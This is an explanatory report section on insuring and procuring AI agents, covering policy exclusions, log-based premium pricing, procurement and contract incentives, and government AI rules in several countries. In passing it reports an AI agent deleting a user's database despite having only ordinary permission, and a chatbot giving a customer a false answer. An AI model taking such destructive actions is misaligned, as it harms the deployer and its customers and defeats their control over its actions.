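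The standard exclusions apply to general liability policies, which don't normally pay for purely financial losses. A claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada would usually fall under professional liability instead. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) says that exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies too, and that most clients haven't checked their cover. The article is written for insurance brokers, who earn more when clients buy more cover, and nobody seems to have measured how many firms have checked.

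The effect of an exclusion depends on whether firms read their policies. A firm that can pay a $10 million claim, and has silent cover at the same premium for either agent, ignores the added expected loss and buys the cheaper agent. If it learns that its insurer has excluded AI, it has to count the full $200,000 of added expected loss and should switch to the better agent. If it doesn't read the exclusion, it keeps the cheaper agent and bears a $10 million risk that it thinks is insured. For the firm with $4 million, an exclusion doesn't change the choice of agent, but it leaves victims with $4 million instead of $10 million.

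#### Policies that name AI

Insurance that explicitly covers AI risks is available but limited. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL among the companies that cover AI-specific risks such as false answers and poor performance. Some products add AI cover to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses, while others are separate policies with limits of up to $50 million. That is more than enough for the firm in the worked example, but Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much. They also say the policies are expensive and often narrow.

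Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are adding wording that explicitly covers AI, while US insurers concentrate on exclusions. According to Reuters, MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies, partly because it is unclear whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker. For example, the agent that deleted Lemkin's database had permission to use it and nobody had broken in, so a policy written to cover hacking might not pay.

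In an October 2025 report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, more than 90% of business leaders said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. An extra 10% may not buy much cover. A firm that now pays $100,000 a year for liability insurance would be offering $10,000, a tenth of the expected loss from even the better agent. Snape (2026) reports a similar reluctance in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*. Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, finds that businesses recognize the risk but expects harder conversations about possible losses and insurance budgets.

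#### What underwriters believe

A premium can correct a manager's misjudgment only if the insurer judges the risk better than the manager does. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, ran a survey in which about 94% of respondents were underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price. Nearly half of respondents thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with the Deloitte survey in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, and conclude that many underwriters are too optimistic.

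The two surveys asked different people different questions, and a company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature system for autonomous agents. Underwriters may also have turned away the worst-run companies, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. A small error in an insurer's estimate could change which agent a firm buys. If the insurer in the worked example estimated the cheaper agent's yearly chance of a claim at 2% instead of 3%, the premiums would differ by $100,000, and the firm would buy the cheaper agent.

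### Pricing from a log of the agent's actions

An insurer could avoid flat premiums if it could see what each agent does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes pricing each job that an agent does for a customer from the log of its actions. The insurer's expected payment for a job is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance that the job leads to a claim.
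- S is the size of the loss, and E is the average over the sizes it could take.
- D is the deductible.
- C is the most the insurer will pay.
- ρ (rho) is the share of the remaining loss that the customer keeps.
- v, between 0 and 1, is a discount for how clearly the log ties the loss to the agent's action.

The same formula works for a year of jobs. Suppose the firm's policy has a $1 million deductible and a $5 million limit, the firm keeps 10%, and v is 0.8. The deductible reduces the $10 million claim to $9 million, of which the insurer covers $5 million. Subtracting the firm's 10% leaves $4.5 million, and multiplying by v gives $3.6 million. The expected payment is $36,000 a year with the better agent and $108,000 with the cheaper one.

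Although the insurer has priced both agents perfectly, the premiums differ by only $72,000, which is less than the cheaper agent saves. The deductible and the limit are meant to discourage carelessness by leaving more of the loss with the firm, but they work only if the manager considers that loss. If the manager looks only at the bills, the deductible and the limit make the premium a weaker signal of the difference in risk.

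In simulated portfolios of 5,000 jobs, spread across four kinds of customer, an insurer that knew only which AI product a customer used mispriced each job by $17,700 on average. One that also knew the customer, the task and the log mispriced it by $569. The flat price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 a job and undercharged financial firms by as much as $55,000. In the simulation, the low-risk customers left, and the price rose toward the cost of insuring financial firms.

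The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. Fixed rules assign a loss to each log, and the pricing method seems to rely on the same rules, so it was bound to do well. An expert review accepted 295 of the 300 loss labels it checked, but the dollar amounts come from public cases, not from insurers' claims. On 1,000 recorded coding sessions, prices set without data on financial customers were off by an average of $1,890 for that group, compared with $6,080 for the flat price, but only 41 of those sessions had a financial customer.

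The worst 5% of losses averaged the same under every pricing method, however accurate, because a premium only changes who pays. Those losses fell when the system used the log to hold back dangerous actions before they took effect. Reviewing 18.8% of the coding sessions in this way gave as much protection as a panel of AI reviewers that checked 51.3% of them.

The researchers conclude that pricing transfers losses and only controls prevent them. That is true once a firm has chosen its agent. But in the worked example, the accurate premium prevents harm by leading the firm to buy a safer agent, and the simulated customers could only keep or cancel their policies. The finding is a good reason for insurers to require checks on irreversible actions, but it doesn't show that premiums have no effect on which agents firms buy.

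The method's inventors also describe two limits. It works only for agents with a fixed role and restricted permissions, because an insurer can't compare the records of agents that might do anything. It also can't spread a loss that hits every customer at once. If a faulty model update has a 1% yearly chance of costing each customer $50,000, an insurer with 10,000 customers has a 1% chance of losing $500 million, and adding customers increases the possible loss.

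### A plan for insuring agents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a way to build this market. Its premium formula multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use, adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many customers suffer the same failure, and divides the result by one minus the insurer's profit margin. Because insurers have few past claims to go on, the paper proposes estimating how often an agent fails by testing it in realistic conditions, and how bad a failure could be by having testers deliberately try to break it.

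These tests work best for common mistakes, because a trial of any practical size would almost certainly miss the $10 million claim. Deliberate attacks could show a manager who thinks the disaster is impossible that the agent could cause it, but they wouldn't show whether the yearly chance is 1% or 3%.

The plan addresses moral hazard through constant monitoring. A firm could get a $100,000 premium by telling the insurer it uses the better agent, then switch to the cheaper one, which would save the firm $120,000 and cost the insurer $200,000. An annual questionnaire would miss the switch. Trout and colleagues want the companies that supply AI models to give insurers data on which model a customer uses, how often its agent takes high-impact actions and whether its human approval steps are working. An insurer with that data could set the premium according to the agent in use, as in the first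 row of the table above.

Other parts of the plan would leave deployers with more of the risk. Three companies supply most of the models, so a defect in one could lead to thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by defects in the underlying model, including hallucinations, but false answers are among the most likely failures of a customer service agent. They acknowledge that without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's own setup caused a loss.

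Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for agents and publishes a safety standard for them, so it would profit if the industry adopted the plan. The paper compares that standard with three others and finds that only this one requires agents to reach set scores in tests. Trout's co-authors take no position on that comparison. The company also estimates that the United States could lose about $200 billion of economic output over a decade without a good insurance market. It based the estimate on an International Monetary Fund forecast and assumed that insurance would raise the country's AI readiness score from 0.71 to 0.79. The forecast doesn't show that insurance would have that effect.

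Trout and colleagues agree with the critics' main objection that insurers tend to keep their loss data to themselves and relax their standards when they compete for customers. They also write that the successes in anesthesia and other fields are not the default outcome. They still think that cover worth billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Large cyber insurers set up their own data-sharing company only in 2021, after the surge in ransomware had begun.

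## Whether procurement rules change what deployers do

A purchasing rule removes the cheaper agent before anyone weighs the risk, whereas an insurance premium raises its price but still lets a manager choose it. If a company or a law bars any agent with more than a 2% yearly chance of causing a $10 million claim, only the better agent in the worked example, at 1%, qualifies. The manager who treats both chances as zero and the firm with only $4 million to lose then both have to buy the better agent, even though their views of the risk haven't changed.

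Shavell concluded in 1984 that rules work better than liability when the people who cause harm couldn't pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. He considered liability better when those people know more about the risk than the regulator does.

The same rule costs a firm $50,000 a year if the firm could have bought the cheaper agent for $0.25 a request. If the firm would have bought it at $0.90, the rule saves the firm and its customers a combined $80,000. If every firm that has to switch is one of these two kinds, the rule is worthwhile when more than about 38% of them would have bought at $0.90.

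A rule can also ban a good combination of agent and safeguards if its limit applies to the agent alone. For example, with $100,000 of human review, the cheaper agent reached the same 1% chance as the better one and cost $20,000 less overall.

The 2% limit is also almost impossible to test. A tester would need to see about 30 million requests without a disaster to be 95% sure that an agent meets it, and this firm would take 150 years to handle that many. Buyers can realistically check only common errors, such as wrong refunds, and design features, such as whether the agent can delete a record without a person's approval.

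### Why contractors cut quality that the contract leaves out

A buyer who knows the risk exactly may still get a worse service than it wants, because no contract can describe everything that matters. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government that needs a service, such as a prison, and a manager who runs it. The two can agree on a basic service and a price, but they can't foresee every change the manager might make later, such as hiring cheaper guards.

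The manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The benefit to the public, B, and the running cost, C, are then

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the value of the quality lost in saving it, and β(i) is the value of the improvements minus their cost. Both sides can see these amounts but couldn't prove them in court, so the contract can't depend on them.

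Effort costs a dollar per unit. The best level of cost-cutting for everyone together is where the last dollar of effort brings a dollar of net benefit:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

A private contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without asking. It keeps the whole saving and bears none of the loss of quality, so it continues until

c′(e) = 1

The contractor doesn't account for the quality lost when it cuts costs, so it cuts too much. It also improves quality too little, because it must negotiate with the government to be paid for any improvement and gets only half the gain.

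A government employee needs permission to cut costs or improve quality, and so takes into account any quality lost by cutting costs. But the employee gets at most half of any gain, and less if someone else could easily take over the job. Employees therefore cut costs too little and improve quality no more than contractors do.

Suppose that effort costing e thousand dollars saves 20√e thousand, that each dollar saved destroys 60 cents of quality, and that the employee is irreplaceable. Leaving quality improvements aside, the results are:

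| Arrangement | Effort spent on cutting costs | Running costs saved | Quality lost | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | $16,000 | $80,000 | $48,000 | $16,000 |
| Government employee | $4,000 | $40,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Private contractor | $100,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 | −$20,000 |

The contractor makes $100,000 from its cuts, and the public loses $120,000. If each dollar saved destroyed only 5 cents of quality, the contractor would do far better than the employee. Hart and colleagues show that contractors in their model always have lower costs, but quality can be higher or lower, since contractors have at least as much reason as employees to improve it.

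Nobody in this model misjudges anything. The government expects the cuts and pays a lower price because of them. A fuller contract or a say over later changes would change the outcome, but telling the government more about the risk would not.

Competition can also solve the problem. If buyers can judge quality and go elsewhere, a contractor that cuts quality has to accept a lower price. Hart and colleagues think buyers can do this for most goods but probably not for health care. With AI agents, buyers can probably judge common errors but not rare disasters. A deployer can usually replace its vendor more easily than a government can replace a prison, so the problem is smaller for simple agents than the model implies. The model fits better once an agent is deeply connected to the deployer's records.

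A private deployer is also less likely to protect quality than the government in the model, which cares about everyone. If lower quality hurts customers who won't complain, the deployer has little reason to object when its vendor cuts costs.

### Paying per task, per resolved case or by lowest price

An agent's vendor has many ways to cut costs without breaking its contract. It can switch to a cheaper underlying model, let the agent do less checking, or pass fewer difficult cases to a person. In the worked example, a vendor that saves 10 cents a request this way earns an extra $20,000 a year. If the change raises the yearly chance of a claim by one percentage point, the expected loss to the deployer and its customers rises by $100,000.

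A vendor that charges per task earns the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, and earns twice if the customer has to come back. Charging per resolved case is better because the vendor earns nothing when the agent visibly fails, but the contract has to define "resolved". The vendor Fin has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Moffatt left Air Canada's chatbot believing its wrong answer, so that definition would probably have counted his conversation as resolved. A deployer could reduce the problem by paying only after several weeks without a complaint, though even then few errors like Moffatt's would be discovered.

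In a lowest-price award, the buyer sets a minimum standard and takes the cheapest bid that meets it, so a vendor gains nothing by exceeding the standard and the cheaper agent is almost certain to win. If the standard in the worked example is at most a 3% yearly chance of a claim, both agents meet it and the cheaper one wins by $120,000. US law requires federal agencies to avoid this method for information technology services where they can.

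The buyer could instead add the expected loss to each bid. The better agent would then win at $400,000 against $480,000, and the $0.25 agent would win at $350,000. Unlike a fixed limit, this method gets both choices right, but the buyer has to estimate the chances of a loss, and a manager who thinks they are zero would add nothing to the bids.

### Quality terms in other public contracts

California has tried this kind of scoring on highways. For some projects, the state ranks contractors by price plus a charge for each day they expect to keep the road under construction, then fines them if they finish late or rewards them if they finish early. Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari reported in 2011 that these projects finished 30% to 40% faster than similar ones, with large benefits to commuters. The contracts made builders pay for delaying commuters, who are third parties, and this worked partly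 because days are easy to count.

Quality that is harder to measure has fared worse. In a 2017 study of 126 English hospital trusts, Veronica Toffolutti and colleagues found that those that outsourced cleaning spent less on it but had roughly 50% more infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. The trusts chose whether to outsource, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

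Payment by volume can also work against the buyer. Mississippi paid private prisons a daily rate for each prisoner. Anita Mukherjee found in 2021 that prisoners in private prisons served about 90 more days than similar prisoners in public ones, mostly because they received more conduct violations. The extra time used up about half of the expected saving, and the private prisons did not reduce reoffending. An agent vendor that charges per conversation has a similar reason to let the number of conversations grow.

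Adding a quality measure doesn't guarantee improvement either. A US job-training program of the 1980s and 1990s rewarded local agencies for how many trainees had jobs soon after leaving. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke showed in 2004 that agencies timed their records of trainees' departures to raise their scores. James Heckman and colleagues had found that the short-term scores were poor predictors of how much the training helped people in the long run. Medicare, the US health program for older people, has tied a small share of hospitals' payments to quality scores since 2012. A 2016 study by José Figueroa and colleagues compared participating hospitals with exempt ones and found no effect on deaths.

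These studies suggest that a quality term works when the buyer can count what it cares about and ties substantial money to it. For an AI agent, this favors terms on repeat contacts, reversed decisions and time to reach a person. Those terms don't cover a rare $10 million mistake.

### The rules that governments apply to themselves

Few government rules on AI set a maximum failure rate. Most require agencies to take steps such as testing or publishing an assessment, and leave the choice of system to officials.

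The strictest American rule is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, sets policy for US federal agencies. The memo applies extra duties to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that some uses are high-impact, including decisions on benefits, fraud detection and hiring. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document seven practices for such systems:

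- testing before use
- an impact assessment that someone outside the project reviews and an official signs
- monitoring
- training for operators
- human oversight
- a way for people to appeal
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

The signature matters because it puts one person's name next to the risk, much as Wiles and colleagues recommend for agents. The assessment must also set out the system's costs and expected savings beside its possible harms. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them.

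OMB's companion memo on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), applies to contracts that agencies have put out to bid since September 30, 2025, and to later renewals. Agencies must test vendors' systems before choosing one, as far as practicable. When agencies run their own evaluations, the vendor should not have access to the test data, so that it cannot tune a system to the test. Contracts must let the agency keep monitoring performance. The memo also encourages agencies to make vendors return to an earlier version if an update performs worse.

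Since October 19, 2026, the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, has had a standard clause for contracts that supply language models. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, the clause covers agents and overrides conflicting terms of service, and contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors have seven days to disclose a material change that makes answers worse or weakens safeguards. The government can test the model and stop using it at any time.

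In the terms of Hart and colleagues' model, the clause gives the government back some control over later changes. A vendor that quietly substituted a cheaper model and lowered the quality would now break its contract. But the penalty is modest, because if the government ends a contract when the vendor is at fault, the vendor pays at most 25% of the order's value toward the cost of removing the system, which is $75,000 on a $300,000 order. The clause generally doesn't cover contractors that use AI only internally, so an agency could still get poor work from a contractor's agent.

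#### Canada, Europe and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. An agency answers a questionnaire about the system, and the score places the system in one of four levels. At level III (a score above 50%) and level IV (above 75%), a person must make the final decision. If the agency earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the system's score is cut by 15%, so a system that scores 56% can fall to level II, where it may decide without a person. The safeguards may justify that, but the agency fills in the questionnaire itself.

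Canada's directive covers software that follows fixed rules. The American memo excludes systems whose behavior is defined entirely by human-written rules, so it would not have counted the averaging in Robodebt or MiDAS as AI. Canada would have required an assessment of both systems before launch and published it. Australian officials had already ignored warnings, so publishing the assessment might have made a difference where the assessment alone would not.

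| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Who approves or waives | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memo on using AI (M-25-21) | AI is a principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety | The seven practices | The chief AI officer can waive a practice | The agency must stop using the system |
| US memo on buying AI (M-25-22) | A new or renewed AI contract | Tests of competing systems and a right to monitor | Many duties apply only where practicable | Whatever the contract provides |
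| Canada's directive | A system makes or supports an administrative decision | A published impact assessment, bias tests and, from level II, expert review | A department's top official approves level III and the Treasury Board level IV | The Treasury Board chooses the sanction |
| EU model contract clauses | The buyer decides to use them | Proof of risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy | The buyer | The supplier must correct the fault |
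| UK transparency standard | A tool strongly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly | A published description of the tool | Departments can withhold sensitive details | No fine |
| Australia's AI policy | Higher-risk uses, such as AI that shapes administrative decisions | An impact assessment, a named owner and an entry in an internal register | Officials within the agency | No fine |

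The European Commission's expert network updated the EU clauses in March 2025. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They don't cover price or liability, so the buyer's main contract still determines who pays for harm. From December 2027, public bodies in the EU must also assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before first using it.

The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023 applies to contracts of every kind. For most contracts above £5 million, it requires public bodies to set at least three performance indicators and publish the results at least once a year. A supplier that performs badly can lose the right to bid for other public contracts, which could cost it far more than a refund.

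Australia's Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle in November 2023 and consulted on the framework a year later. The AI policy in the table, whose stricter second version began to apply in December 2025, is an instruction to agencies. That policy probably doesn't cover a fixed formula like Robodebt's, so the proposed framework matters more for preventing another Robodebt.

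### What agencies have done with the rules

An agency can comply with a trigger-based rule by deciding that its AI use doesn't trigger it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes advice that the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, sent to departments in August. Although hiring is on the list of presumed high-impact uses, the office concluded that AI which evaluates applicants usually isn't high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the evidence supplies the real basis for the decision. Tools judged not to be high-impact don't need testing before use or an impact assessment.

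Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies have often reasoned this way in their public lists of AI uses. Anex-Ries added that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without making the decision. New York City employers can make the same argument as the agencies about software that doesn't "substantially" assist them. The office thinks agencies had been too cautious and had treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Anex-Ries and the office could both be right, since an agency might hesitate over a harmless tool for drafting job announcements and still rely too heavily on one that ranks applicants.

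The exemption is safe only if the official's review is real. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers missed most of the errors they were checking for, though they had only 20 minutes. Staff cuts make careful review less likely. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the word "untenable" to an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture. If other agencies are in the same position, human oversight will be nominal and the AI system will in effect make the decisions.

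The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) gives chief AI officers conflicting duties. It describes them as "change agents and AI advocates" who promote adoption, but it also lets them waive safeguards they consider too burdensome. The memo limits this conflict by requiring officers to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and to renew it every year. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* adds that agencies must now disclose their waivers publicly, which the Biden administration's version did not explicitly require.

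Deadlines have also slipped. In December 2024, under the Biden-era rules, agencies listed about 230 uses that could affect rights or safety, and about 200 had received extensions. Auditors still find basic gaps. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the Small Business Administration's inspector general said in September that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of its high-impact uses.

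Canada and the United Kingdom have published few assessments or records relative to the number of systems they run. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University compiled a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government. At the time, the federal government had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools probably didn't need one, because they make no decisions about people. But in 2021 The Globe and Mail reported that Canada's Department of National Defence had used AI services in recruiting without completing an assessment. In the United Kingdom, a parliamentary committee counted 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government had made them compulsory for its departments.

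Public cases of an agency shutting down a system because of one of these rules are hard to find. The rules may have little effect, or they may lead departments to abandon purchases after bad tests, which departments have no reason to announce. Researchers could find out by comparing the systems agencies tested with those they bought, but agencies seldom publish both.

Political changes also make the rules less dependable. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required new contract terms on ideological neutrality by March 2026 and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. By October, the General Services Administration had replaced most of that language in its clause with "reasonable efforts" to be accurate. Vendors have little reason to redesign an agent for a requirement that may end before the contract does.

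### Certificates as a condition of purchase

Private buyers rarely run impact assessments, but many ask vendors for a certificate. Since 2024, Microsoft has included ISO/IEC 42001 certification in its requirements for some suppliers of AI systems. A certificate saves effort because one audit can serve hundreds of customers. As in Kunreuther and Pauly's model, many of these customers would not find it worthwhile to pay for a test alone.

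The value of a certificate depends on what the auditor examined. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI. An auditor checks that a company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The standard sets no limit on how often a product may fail. A vendor could sell both the cheaper and the better agent under the same certificate, so requiring the certificate would not help a buyer tell them apart.

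AIUC-1, the standard for agents that Trout's employer publishes, is closer to a product test because it sets minimum scores. The vendor has to repeat the tests at least every three months, which matters because it can replace the underlying model overnight. Trout and colleagues urge governments to recognize effective private standards in their purchasing, which would benefit Trout's employer. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. But a certified lamp behaves much the same in every house, whereas an agent's risk depends on which records it can change and what its deployer tells it to do.

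A certificate can also make a deployer less careful. Suppose the cheaper agent's vendor earns one by making changes that cut the yearly chance of a claim from 3% to 2%. A firm that had been spending $100,000 a year on human review, which brought the chance down to 1%, decides that the certificate makes review unnecessary. Its customers now face twice the risk, and its budget shows the $100,000 saving but not the equal rise in expected loss.

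What auditors report can depend on who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually were. The researchers then assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less. A vendor that chooses and pays its own certifier has the arrangement those factories had before the change.

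Weak certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from the seal, and TRUSTe hadn't turned enough of them away.

Other standards have done better. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety management certificate, and found that American workplaces had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses after earning it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it certifies how a company is run, so auditing management can reduce harm. But employers already had to record injuries, so managers could track their progress and researchers could measure the effect. Buyers who require a certificate for an agent could similarly make the vendor report failures after the sale, and they could keep testing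 the agent on their own cases.
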